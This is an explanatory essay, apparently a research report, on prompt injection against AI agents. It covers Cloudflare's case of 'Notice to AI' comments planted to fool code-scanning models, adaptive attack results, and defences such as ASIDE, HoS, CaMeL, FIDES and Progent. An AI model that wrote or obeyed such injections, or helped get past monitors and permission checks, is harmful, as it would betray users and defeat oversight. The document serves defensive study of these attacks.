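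Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) gives a rare look at an attempt to fool a deployed defence. Cloudflare runs customers' programs on its network and uses language models to look for abusive ones. In March 2026 its researchers found a script for disguising internet traffic. It contained thousands of lines of comments in many languages, headed "Notice to AI" and meant to persuade the model that the code was safe.

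Cloudflare then added similar comments to 100 scripts that it knew to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models on them. Adding between one and 20 comments cut one cheap model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. But when comments made up more than a quarter of a file, the models caught 99% of the scripts, so the real attacker had probably made detection more likely. When comments made up less than 1% of a file, the models caught only 53%, compared with 67% without any comments. File size may explain much of this fall, which Cloudflare attributes to the subtlety of the comments. Comments make up a smaller share of a large file, and the models caught only 12% to 18% of scripts over three megabytes, whether or not they contained comments. An attacker could therefore do better by hiding the code in a large software library, without using injection.

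### Are most attackers lazy?

Herley's work suggests that modest resistance may be enough for most people. When he wrote, about two billion people used the internet, and most ignored most security advice yet escaped regular harm. If there had been two million attackers, there would have been a thousand users for each. An attack also has to be profitable on average, counting failed attempts, so attackers leave many weaknesses alone.

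Herley distinguishes scalable attacks such as spam, whose costs barely rise with the number of victims, from attacks that take separate work on each victim, such as guessing a password from the name of someone's dog. His earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that targeted attackers need victims of unusually high value and a way to tell who they are.

Finding such victims can be very hard. Let *d* be the share of people worth attacking and *T* the share of attacks that have to pay off. The attacker needs some visible sign that is more common among profitable victims than among others by a factor of about

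*T*/*d*

If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 has to succeed, an attacker needs to pick targets by a sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among other people, and few signs meet that standard.

Capable AI weakens this argument because it can do the separate work on each victim. If an agent researched each target and wrote the payload for a hundredth of the previous cost, the attacker could afford to fail a hundred times as often. *T* would fall from one in 20 to one in 2,000, and a sign only five times more common would be enough. In the invoice example, cutting the cost of research from $20,000 to $200 would lower the break-even value from $2.25 million to $270,000 at a 1% chance of success. The number of human attackers would also matter less.

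AI doesn't remove every obstacle for attackers. Banks can still reverse transfers, and money mules are still hard to find. But an agent that can make purchases or publish software may let an attacker use the user's permissions to get something valuable without either problem.

Lazy attackers can also start working harder when they need to. Spammers adapted to some of Hotmail's new techniques within a week, and we can't tell from the crude injections on the web today what attackers would do if those stopped being profitable. Many would probably switch to users of weaker models first. The swarm broke three models with published weights in almost every scenario, so an attacker has little reason to pay more to break Argon if the users of those models are worth as much. A resistant model therefore protects its users partly because attackers have easier targets, and that part of the protection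 will shrink as those targets disappear.

For now, Herley's view probably holds for most people who use a well-trained assistant with ordinary email. It is much less reassuring for the owner of an agent like Cline's, because the agent's setup was public and an attacker could reach thousands of computers through that single target.

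## Which changes in design contained spam and malware

A defender can make attacks harder without recognising them. Email providers and software companies often did this by changing how mail and programs worked, so that a method of attack failed whatever the message or file looked like. Such changes, rather than better detection, ended the contest over SQL injection, an attack on databases. They were only part of what contained spam and malware, because attackers usually found another route and filters still had to stop much of what they sent.

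### Refusing mail by where it comes from

A spammer can reword a message for free but needs an internet address to send it from. Blocklists are shared lists of addresses that have recently sent spam, and a mail server that uses one can refuse mail from those addresses before reading it. In 2011 Yahoo refused about 80% of incoming mail this way, according to the economists Rao and Reiley.

An address goes on a blocklist only after someone notices spam from it. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman reported in 2007 that most lists changed only once an hour. Some spammers therefore bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the block took effect, then switched to another. Others rented hijacked home computers, each with its own address. Blocklists also stopped legitimate mail when a sender inherited a listed address or shared one with a spammer.

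Many internet providers closed port 25, the channel that mail servers use to reach each other, on home connections. A home computer then had to send mail through its provider's own server, which could limit the amount. Some providers blocked only outgoing traffic, so spammers sent the outgoing half of each connection through an unblocked machine and had the replies go to a blocked one. The mail then seemed to come from the blocked machine. Spammers also used hijacked webmail accounts, since few mail server operators are willing to refuse everything from a large webmail provider.

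Defenders also targeted the businesses behind spam. In March 2011, Microsoft and US law enforcement seized the servers that controlled Rustock, a very large network of hijacked computers. The computers stayed infected, but nobody could send them orders. Worldwide spam fell by about a third, though other networks continued to operate.

Payment processing was another weak point for spammers. Researchers led by Kirill Levchenko bought goods advertised in spam and found in 2011 that three banks handled the payments for 95% of the drugs, software and replica goods they studied. Finding a new bank may take a merchant weeks, far longer than the minutes a spammer needs to register a new web address. Card companies and brand owners began getting merchants' accounts closed, which hurt a business with such thin margins. Closing these accounts didn't stop phishing, because phishers don't need them.

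Requiring a sender's computer to solve a time-consuming puzzle for every message might have made bulk spam unprofitable. The puzzles would take little computing time for an ordinary person but a lot for a spammer. Heckerman and colleagues pointed out that the plan could work only if most senders took part, and that senders had little reason to join before then. Microsoft built such puzzles into Outlook 2007, but they never became standard across email.

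### Proving which domain sent a message

Email's original protocol lets anyone write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now help a receiving server to check it:

- With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail.
- With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature against a key that the domain has published.
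- With DMARC, the owner tells receivers what to do when neither check confirms the domain in the "From" line, for example to reject the message.

These checks make it much harder to forge a bank's exact address. They can't establish that a sender is honest, though, and spammers soon registered their own domains with the correct records. When SenderID, a relative of SPF, came out in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did. By 2007, almost 40% of legitimate mail complied with it. The main benefit was that filters could learn which domains to trust. Seltzer (2009), in *The Spammers Have Won, but We'll Survive*, judged that DKIM did more to get good mail delivered than to stop spam, because receivers still had to decide what to do with unsigned mail and unknown domains.

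Authentication spread faster once large providers required it. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75% after Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. From February 2024, Google also required senders of 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users to authenticate them strongly, let people unsubscribe with one click and keep spam complaints below a set rate. Yahoo introduced similar rules. Dark Reading reported later that year that Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion. The number of domains adding DMARC records each month had doubled to about 110,000. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that stricter enforcement, including permanent rejections, began in November 2025.

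These figures measure compliance better than safety. The count of unauthenticated messages falls whether an honest newsletter or a spammer starts signing its mail. Many domains also remain easy to forge. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* reports that 52.2% of the domains in one survey had no DMARC record. The same survey found that the share of phishing emails accepted in the United States had fallen from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2%. That is closer to a measure of harm, but the figure is from EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC services.

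Attackers have meanwhile been using channels that these standards don't cover. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, records a 40% rise in phishing by text message and a 20% rise in phishing by phone between the first and second quarters of 2026, though both might have grown even without the standards.

The changes also favoured large providers. Gmail receives enough mail to learn the reputation of many domains, while a company that runs its own mail server has to get that information from someone else. This is one reason so many organisations have moved their mail to a few large firms. That concentration let Google and Yahoo impose in months requirements that senders had not widely adopted voluntarily in nearly 20 years, but it also let a few companies decide whose mail is delivered.

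### Closing routes for malware

Older versions of Windows could run a program automatically when someone plugged in a USB stick, and worms spread by copying themselves onto every stick plugged into an infected computer. In February 2011 Microsoft distributed an update that turned off this feature, AutoRun, for USB sticks. By May, according to Microsoft, infections by worms that abused AutoRun had fallen by 59% on Windows XP and 74% on Vista, compared with 2010. Some worms survived because they could also spread in other ways, such as by guessing passwords on a company's network.

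Blocking Office macros had a more mixed result. Macros are small programs inside documents, and for years criminals emailed documents with instructions to switch them on. In 2022 Microsoft made Office block macros by default in files that Windows had marked as coming from the internet. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while their use of shortcut files and of container files such as disk images rose by about 175%. Files inside a disk image often didn't carry the internet mark. Much of the shift happened before the block had reached most users, so attackers seem to have switched as soon as Microsoft announced its plans.

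Code signing does for programs roughly what DKIM does for mail. A valid signature shows whose key signed a program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher is honest or still controls the key. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two hardware companies. Whoever published the rogue Cline release exploited the same kind of trust by using a genuine Cline token.

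App stores review programs before publication and can withdraw bad ones. Google reported that in 2018 harmful apps were on 0.08% of Android devices that used only its own store, and on 0.68% of those that also installed apps from elsewhere. People who install apps from elsewhere may take more risks in general, so the store probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The store's review also relies on scanning, which is still a form of detection.

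Phones combine app stores with sandboxing, in which the operating system confines each app to its own files and whatever else the user allows. Sandboxing works without anyone having to determine whether an app is malicious. But it doesn't protect data that the user lets a malicious app read, such as the address book.

The buffer overflow is the flaw in ordinary software that most resembles prompt injection. A program copies outside data into a space that is too small, and the excess overwrites memory that controls what the program does next. Pant and colleagues describe about three decades of defences. StackGuard, in 1998, placed a check value in memory so that a program could detect some overflows. Other defences moved code to unpredictable addresses, and from 2003 processors could block anything stored as data from running as code. Attackers got round that last defence by using their data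 to make the program run pieces of its own code in sequence.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java remove the flaw by preventing a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024 as it moved new code to such languages. A lot of older code remains, and a memory-safe program can still have other flaws.

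### SQL injection

Websites use the language SQL to give commands to their databases. In an SQL injection, someone types part of a command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. The two lines below look up a customer's email address, first in the vulnerable way and then with a parameterised query.

```
db.execute("SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
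db.execute("SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Suppose the customer is called O'Brien. The first line pastes the name into the command. The database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name, tries to parse the rest as SQL and returns an error. An attacker could put valid SQL after the apostrophe, and the database would run it.

In the second line, the question mark stands in for the name, which the database receives separately. The database works out the structure of the command without the name, so nothing in the name can change that structure. It looks for a customer called O'Brien, and it would treat an attacker's text as a name too.

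The database doesn't check whether the name looks suspicious, so an adaptive attacker has no check to evade. For values passed this way, the defence meets the impossibility standard. But it protects only the queries that use it, and developers can't use it for some parts of a command, such as the name of a table. In 2023 criminals used one SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

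In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. The attack dates from the 1990s and has a sound remedy, but it took a decade of breaches before safer habits and better defaults became normal.

### Which contests ended and which moved

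SQL injection ended wherever developers used the fix consistently, and AutoRun worms permanently lost their main way of spreading. Buffer overflows are slowly disappearing as new code replaces old. Spam is contained, but phishing has mostly moved to other channels, and malicious attachments have mostly moved to other file types.

The difference lies largely in what users had to give up. A parameterised query does everything the vulnerable version was meant to do, and few people missed AutoRun on USB sticks. But people want email from strangers, such as new customers and job applicants, so providers couldn't block it all. They could only make email harder to abuse and keep filtering.

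Defenders therefore continued to rely heavily on filters. In 2023, after two decades of blocklists and authentication, Gmail was still blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. The design changes made filtering easier by removing much of the spam before anyone read it and by letting filters judge a sender's identity, which is harder to change than a message's wording. Filters also dealt with some of the attacks that had moved elsewhere.

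Like an email provider, an agent that reads email or the web takes in text from strangers because its users want it to. It could do so safely if its model could keep that text separate from its instructions, as a database can store the name O'Brien without treating the apostrophe as part of a command.

### The NCSC's argument

David C argues that training probably can't hold against adaptive attackers. A database handles commands and data differently, so a parameterised query enforces an existing distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, so training, markers and filters are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete remedy.

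David C prefers to think of a model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its privileges. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV to make a recruiter's model approve it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to limit the damage with ordinary software, and to avoid using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because early failures may reveal an attacker.

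The argument describes standard models well, but it doesn't prove that every model must work this way. A model can predict the next token and also track where each earlier token came from. Pant and colleagues exclude several designs from their impossibility theorem, including those that process trusted and untrusted text separately and those that keep untrusted text from reaching the parts that control actions.

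### Building the separation into the model

Models do not reliably identify who is speaking from markers in the text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it was treating a passage as the user's words, a tool result or its own reasoning. The training passages were identical apart from their markers, so the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. Yet the classifiers still identified text in the style of a model's reasoning as reasoning when the markers labelled it as the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

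Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the model so that every token carries its role from the start. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and normally uses the same embedding for a word wherever it appears. ASIDE leaves instructions alone but takes the numbers of each data token in pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

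The surrounding software marks which tokens are data, so an email's wording cannot change its label. Zverev and colleagues trained six small open models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They measured how well the models followed an instruction when it appeared among the instructions and ignored it when it appeared in the data. The scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of ordinary models. Attacks also succeeded less often on average.

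| Test of indirect injection | Ordinary model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar format | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar format | 45% | 36% |

The rotation seems to cause much of the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected text the embeddings of instructions, a model obeyed it almost twice as often. But the averages hide large differences between models. On the familiar StruQ format, attack success fell from 47% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B and hardly at all for Llama 2 7B. All these attacks were static, and each test was a single exchange without tools.

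In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ASIDE on an agent by adapting it to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The adapted model completed only 10% of AgentDojo tasks and almost none on three other benchmarks, because it could no longer call tools properly. Three of ASIDE's developers took part in this work, so the team is unlikely to have misapplied the method.

Shilov and colleagues instead changed how the model uses labelled text. A language model contains many attention heads, components that each set the weight given to every earlier token. Their method, HoS, multiplies that weight by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's source. If a head would give equal weight to the user's request and an injected instruction, a gate of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the instruction changes the split from 50:50 to about 91:9. Each head has its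 own gates, so some heads can give an email almost no weight while others still use it. For Llama 3.3 70B, this means training only 46,080 numbers and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

They tested HoS with RL-Hammer, which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. The table shows the highest success rate any of their attackers reached.

| Defence | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.3 70B |
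|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% |
| SecAlign++ | 85% | 82% |
| HoS | 10% | 1% |

This is a big improvement over SecAlign++ with the same training examples, but a better search might find attacks that succeed more often. The attacker that reached 10% had trained against the SecAlign++ model. An attacker trained against HoS reached only 3%, probably because it succeeded too rarely in training to learn much. Shilov and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol refine a gradient attack against HoS over 50 rounds. That attack, which had access to the model's weights, still succeeded on half of the test cases, using about three times as much compute as it needed against the undefended model.

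*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) combines both ideas. The model adds a source label to each token's embedding and adjusts the attention between each pair of tokens according to their sources. In tests on four sets of injections, attacks almost never succeeded, and the model also withstood attacks optimised against it with full access to its weights. The two teams used different attacks, so we can't tell from these results whether this design is stronger than HoS.

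Separation can also make an agent less useful. HoS cut the share of AgentDyn tasks that Llama completed from 33.7% to 18.3%, perhaps because some of those tasks require following legitimate instructions from third parties. It also cut how often GPT-OSS-20B warned the user about an injection in an email, from 11% to 3%. When a model ignores an attack without reporting it, that user is protected, but the provider has no reason to look for the attacker.

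None of these designs gives a model the equivalent of a parameterised query. A database can store O'Brien's name without interpreting it, but an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it, so the email must be able to influence the output. If every gate in HoS closed completely, the assistant couldn't read the email. Even a model that never followed an instruction in an email could still treat a false statement in one as true, as in the earlier refund example.

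## Agent designs that limit what an injection can do

A developer who expects some injections to succeed can still limit the damage by putting ordinary software between the model and its tools. The software decides which tool calls to carry out, whatever the model has read, so an attacker who fools the model still has to find a harmful action that the software allows.

An agent's login usually lets it do far more than its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. The email assistant works through its user's account, so the mail server will accept any command the user could give, including one to delete the inbox. The developer has to add narrower limits on what the assistant can do.

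### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read text the attacker can write, have access to private data and be able to send that data out. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, however persuasive the injection is.

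Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. Such routes are easy to overlook. For example, an assistant that can display images from the web can leak a password by requesting an image whose address contains it. Users can also recreate the problem by connecting several tools to one agent. One GitHub connector had the whole combination by itself, because it could read bug reports from strangers, read private code and publish proposed changes.

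An attacker who wants to delete files or make a payment doesn't need to send any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these attacks too. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

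If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Meta gives the example of an email assistant. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders (leaving B and C), run it in a test environment without private data (A and C), or require a person to check any draft addressed to someone other than a trusted recipient (A and B).

Cline's bug-sorting agent had all three properties, so under Meta's rule a person would have had to approve the command to install an unknown package.

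The rule is easy to apply but coarse. It treats marking an email as read much like wiring money, since both change something. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026), which describes a version that marks the three properties with colours, adds that the rule works only if the labels are right, and that attackers may find a way to manipulate a previously trustworthy source. Most people want an email assistant that reads strangers' messages, knows the rest of the inbox and can reply, so under the rule they would have to keep approving its actions. Other designs reduce the number of approvals by tracking individual pieces of data.

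### A planner that never reads untrusted text

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A planner takes the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never receives the text of emails or web pages. A quarantined reader processes that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's output under a name such as $email-summary-1. The planner can then ask the software to display $email-summary-1 without receiving its contents.

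An injection can still fool the reader. The reader can't act on it, but the stored values can be wrong. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner correctly has the software send the document to whatever address the reader finds. If an attacker has added instructions to the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address, and the software will send the document there.

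### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python.
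2. A special interpreter runs the program. It calls the tools, and it calls the reader whenever the program needs a value from untrusted text, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from other values carries their history with it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of policies. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

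For the request to check for urgent emails, the planner might write this program:

```
summaries = []
for email in get_unread_emails():
    if ask_reader("Is this urgent?", email, answer=bool):
        summaries.append(ask_reader("Summarise this.", email, answer=str))
show_user(summaries)
```

An injection in the marketing email can make the reader label that email urgent or summarize it falsely. It can't get the deadline email marked as read, because the planner wrote the program before anyone opened the inbox and included no such step. It also can't remove the deadline from the results, because the reader processes each email separately. But that second protection depends on how the planner wrote the program. If the program had given the reader the whole inbox at once, the injection could have made the reader leave the deadline out. CaMeL would have allowed this, since it always permits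 showing the user a summary.

Now suppose the user also asks the assistant to write to Priya, who is handling the contract and whose address is in the deadline email. The program gains two lines:

```
address = ask_reader("Find Priya's address.", email, answer=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="I will meet the deadline.")
```

The interpreter records that the address came from an email and treats it as untrusted. A sensible policy would let the message go if the address is already in the user's contacts, and otherwise show the address to the user for approval. This closes the gap in Willison's original design, as long as the user notices a wrong address.

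CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program and that no value goes anywhere the policies forbid. Within those limits it meets the impossibility standard, because an attacker can't bypass the interpreter by rewording the injection. The guarantee depends on an honest user request, correct policies and an interpreter without bugs.

Information can also leak without any forbidden transfer. For example, if a program fetches a public web page once for every email from the user's bank, the page's owner can learn the number of emails by counting the visits. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two similar side channels against their own system, one of which uses errors that the attacker triggers.

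CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. These results appear in a review by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. A smaller model can do the reading, which is easier than planning, and this avoids some of the extra cost. That model could also run on the user's computer, so that the company providing the planner never sees the user's mail.

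### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from Microsoft called FIDES. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both FIDES and CaMeL as versions of the planner-and-reader pattern, but FIDES's planner works step by step and doesn't have to write its whole plan in advance. The software hides a tool result from it only if seeing the result would make the planner less trustworthy.

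Every piece of data has a label that records who may read it and who could have written it. When the agent combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the software calculates the new label:

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x*, *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

Suppose the user and Priya may read the contract email, while the user and Omar may read an email about salaries. Only the user may read a summary of both. The software will send a message only if

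recipients ⊆ readers(message)

so it refuses to send that summary to Priya. A separate rule covers actions with serious consequences, which the agent may take only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. If the planner has read the marketing email, the software can therefore refuse to mark anything as read.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from an untrusted email, such as whether it asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the reader to answering yes or no and pass the answer to the planner. An attacker can make that answer wrong, but can't put an instruction in it. Red Hat describes a related design that converts untrusted text into a few approved types of data before a more powerful agent sees it. Developers have to build this design separately for each application, and the agent sometimes fails at its task because the conversion removed something it needed.

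Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With the label checks on, none succeeded against either FIDES or an ordinary agent. The checks therefore provided the security, while hiding text from the planner was meant to make the agent more useful. The table shows how many tasks each version completed without attacks.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads |
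|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks. But a company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with the agent it already has, which runs without checks. On average, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the agent without checks completed 84%. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o mixing up the names of hidden values. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the lead over the ordinary agent with checks doubled to 16%, so current models would probably do better. Other failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are designed to prevent. The tested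 version also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which might have let the agent complete some of these tasks.

### Progent and its permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is easier to add to an existing agent because it leaves the agent as it is and checks every tool call against a list of rules. A rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages, but only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

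A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything. For the request to check for urgent emails, the rules might allow the agent only to read unread mail, so the software would block an attempt to mark a message as read. The model also updates the rules as the agent works, because some tasks need more tools than the first rules allow. An attacker could exploit these updates by using the marketing email to get the rule-writing model to allow marking messages as read.

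Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old rules with the new ones. New rules that allow nothing beyond the old ones take effect at once. Any others need a person's approval, so an injection can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness. But Shi and colleagues got this result while approving every request automatically, to represent a careless user. In that setting the solver can't stop anything, so the protection depended on GPT-4o writing sensible rules after reading the attacker's text. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. Three adaptive attacks aimed at the rule-writing model raised the success rate only slightly.

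### Adaptive attacks on these designs

Adaptive searches have broken most filters, so system-level designs need the same kind of test. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, attacked ten defences on five models. Six times for each target, the attacker model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given earlier payloads ranked by success rate, suggested why some had failed and wrote a new one. It wasn't told which defence was in use, and each payload had to work on several user requests. The table shows some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

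| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Static attacks that succeeded | AutoDojo attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (system-level) | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent (system-level) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE (system-level) | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL (system-level) | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

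The system-level defences held up much better than the filters. AutoDojo did better than the static attack against only one of the four, DRIFT, probably because DRIFT asks a language model during the task whether an instruction conflicts with the user's request, and an attacker can fool that model. CaMeL and ROPE check where each value came from, so rewording a payload doesn't help against them. (Ma and some of the same colleagues also developed ROPE.) The summary chart in *AutoDojo* shows only Progent, of five strong defences, keeping its protection, but the chart leaves out CaMeL and ROPE, which also kept theirs.

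CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed far more in this test than in its developers' own. The share fell from 66.7% to 26.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 70.2% to 40.4% for the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. All five models tested were small or inexpensive, and writing a correct program in advance takes more skill than reacting to each result. The drop should be smaller for the best current models, though the test doesn't show by how much.

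This looks like a poor trade-off for Haiku, because the attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time without any defence and 0.5% with CaMeL. But six attempts are a weak attack compared with the searches that Nasr and colleagues ran. A stronger attacker would probably succeed much more often against the undefended model, but only slightly more often against CaMeL.

Ma and colleagues also used AgentDyn, the benchmark with longer and more open-ended tasks. Progent cut task completion there from 46.7% to 6.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini with Progent still succeeded 12.7% of the time, more often than the model completed its tasks. ROPE did much better, with GPT-4o-mini completing 43.3% of tasks and 2.9% of attacks succeeding. AgentDyn's developers had earlier found that CaMeL completed no tasks.

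Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent using a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. Progent cut the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then tried to get the rule-writing model to permit the harmful action by presenting it as a routine step that someone had already authorised. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Its gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to follow it, so the low success rate could be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

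The retest was also small, with eight user tasks in each of three areas, and it used one handwritten attack template instead of searching for effective attacks. The team works for LaunchSafe, a company that builds tools of this kind, but it disclosed these limits. It also reported that Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task and that the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%.

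Neither study tested the most serious threat to these designs, an attacker who knows the rules and looks for a way to cause harm using only permitted actions. A search that optimises wording will rarely find such a way by accident. The low success rates are therefore good evidence that rewording doesn't defeat rules enforced by software, but much weaker evidence that the rules themselves are right.

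### False content and permitted harm

Ma and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. An attacker who can add text to the file writes what looks like an ordinary payment notice with a new account number. PIGuard does not flag it, and the agent pays the attacker.

A system that tracks data can detect that the account number came from an untrusted file, but the number on a genuine bill comes from an untrusted file too. If the software refuses all such payments, the agent can't do what the user asked, and if it allows them, the attacker gets paid. Asking the user works only if the user knows the right number. The software could compare the number with accounts the user has paid before, which would work for the electricity bill but not for a first bill from a new plumber. As with the travel refund, the agent needs a record that the sender can't edit.

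None of these designs covers injections that only change what the agent tells its user. If an email falsely states that the contract deadline has moved by a week, CaMeL will run its program correctly and show the user the wrong date. The published success rates don't fully reflect this gap, because Costa and colleagues didn't count attacks that only altered text, and Shi and colleagues left out two that steered the user towards a different hotel. CaMeL's few failures in *AutoDojo* all came from the travel tasks, perhaps because of this gap.

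An attacker can also do harm through actions that the rules allow. FIDES can require that the user supply a message's recipient while letting the message's text depend on a web page. The attacker can't choose the recipient but can influence the text, which the recipient may trust because it comes from a colleague. Similarly, a coding agent with permission to edit a program can add a security flaw without making a forbidden call.

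### Who writes the rules and who approves the exceptions

People have to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. Ma and colleagues didn't run it on AgentDyn because each group of tasks would have needed its own extensive policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he still hasn't fully mastered the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service, and he doubts that ordinary users will do better with agents.

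Labels can be wrong too. These systems generally trust whatever the user types, but a user may paste in text from a malicious web page. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer, but every forgotten label would then block legitimate work, and developers would be tempted to switch the checks off.

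When the rules don't settle a case, most of these designs ask the user, who may approve without reading. If a user sees 50 requests a day and one in 10,000 comes from an attack, the first malicious request will appear after an average of 200 days. By then the user will have approved thousands of harmless requests and is unlikely to be paying attention. Even experts have such lapses, as when the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. An attacker can also write the injection so that the request looks routine, and some requests, such as marking an email as read, look routine anyway.

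Some products now ask users for approval less often. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. This mode lets the agent take most actions without asking. It spares users hundreds of requests they would have approved anyway, but it also removes a check that a careful user might have applied.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

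Rules work best when the user's request already determines what the agent should do. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left open. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies everything. "Pay the bill in this file" specifies the action but not the amount or the recipient. "Do all the tasks on my to-do list", with a link to the list, specifies almost nothing, so no software can determine from the request alone which actions to allow.

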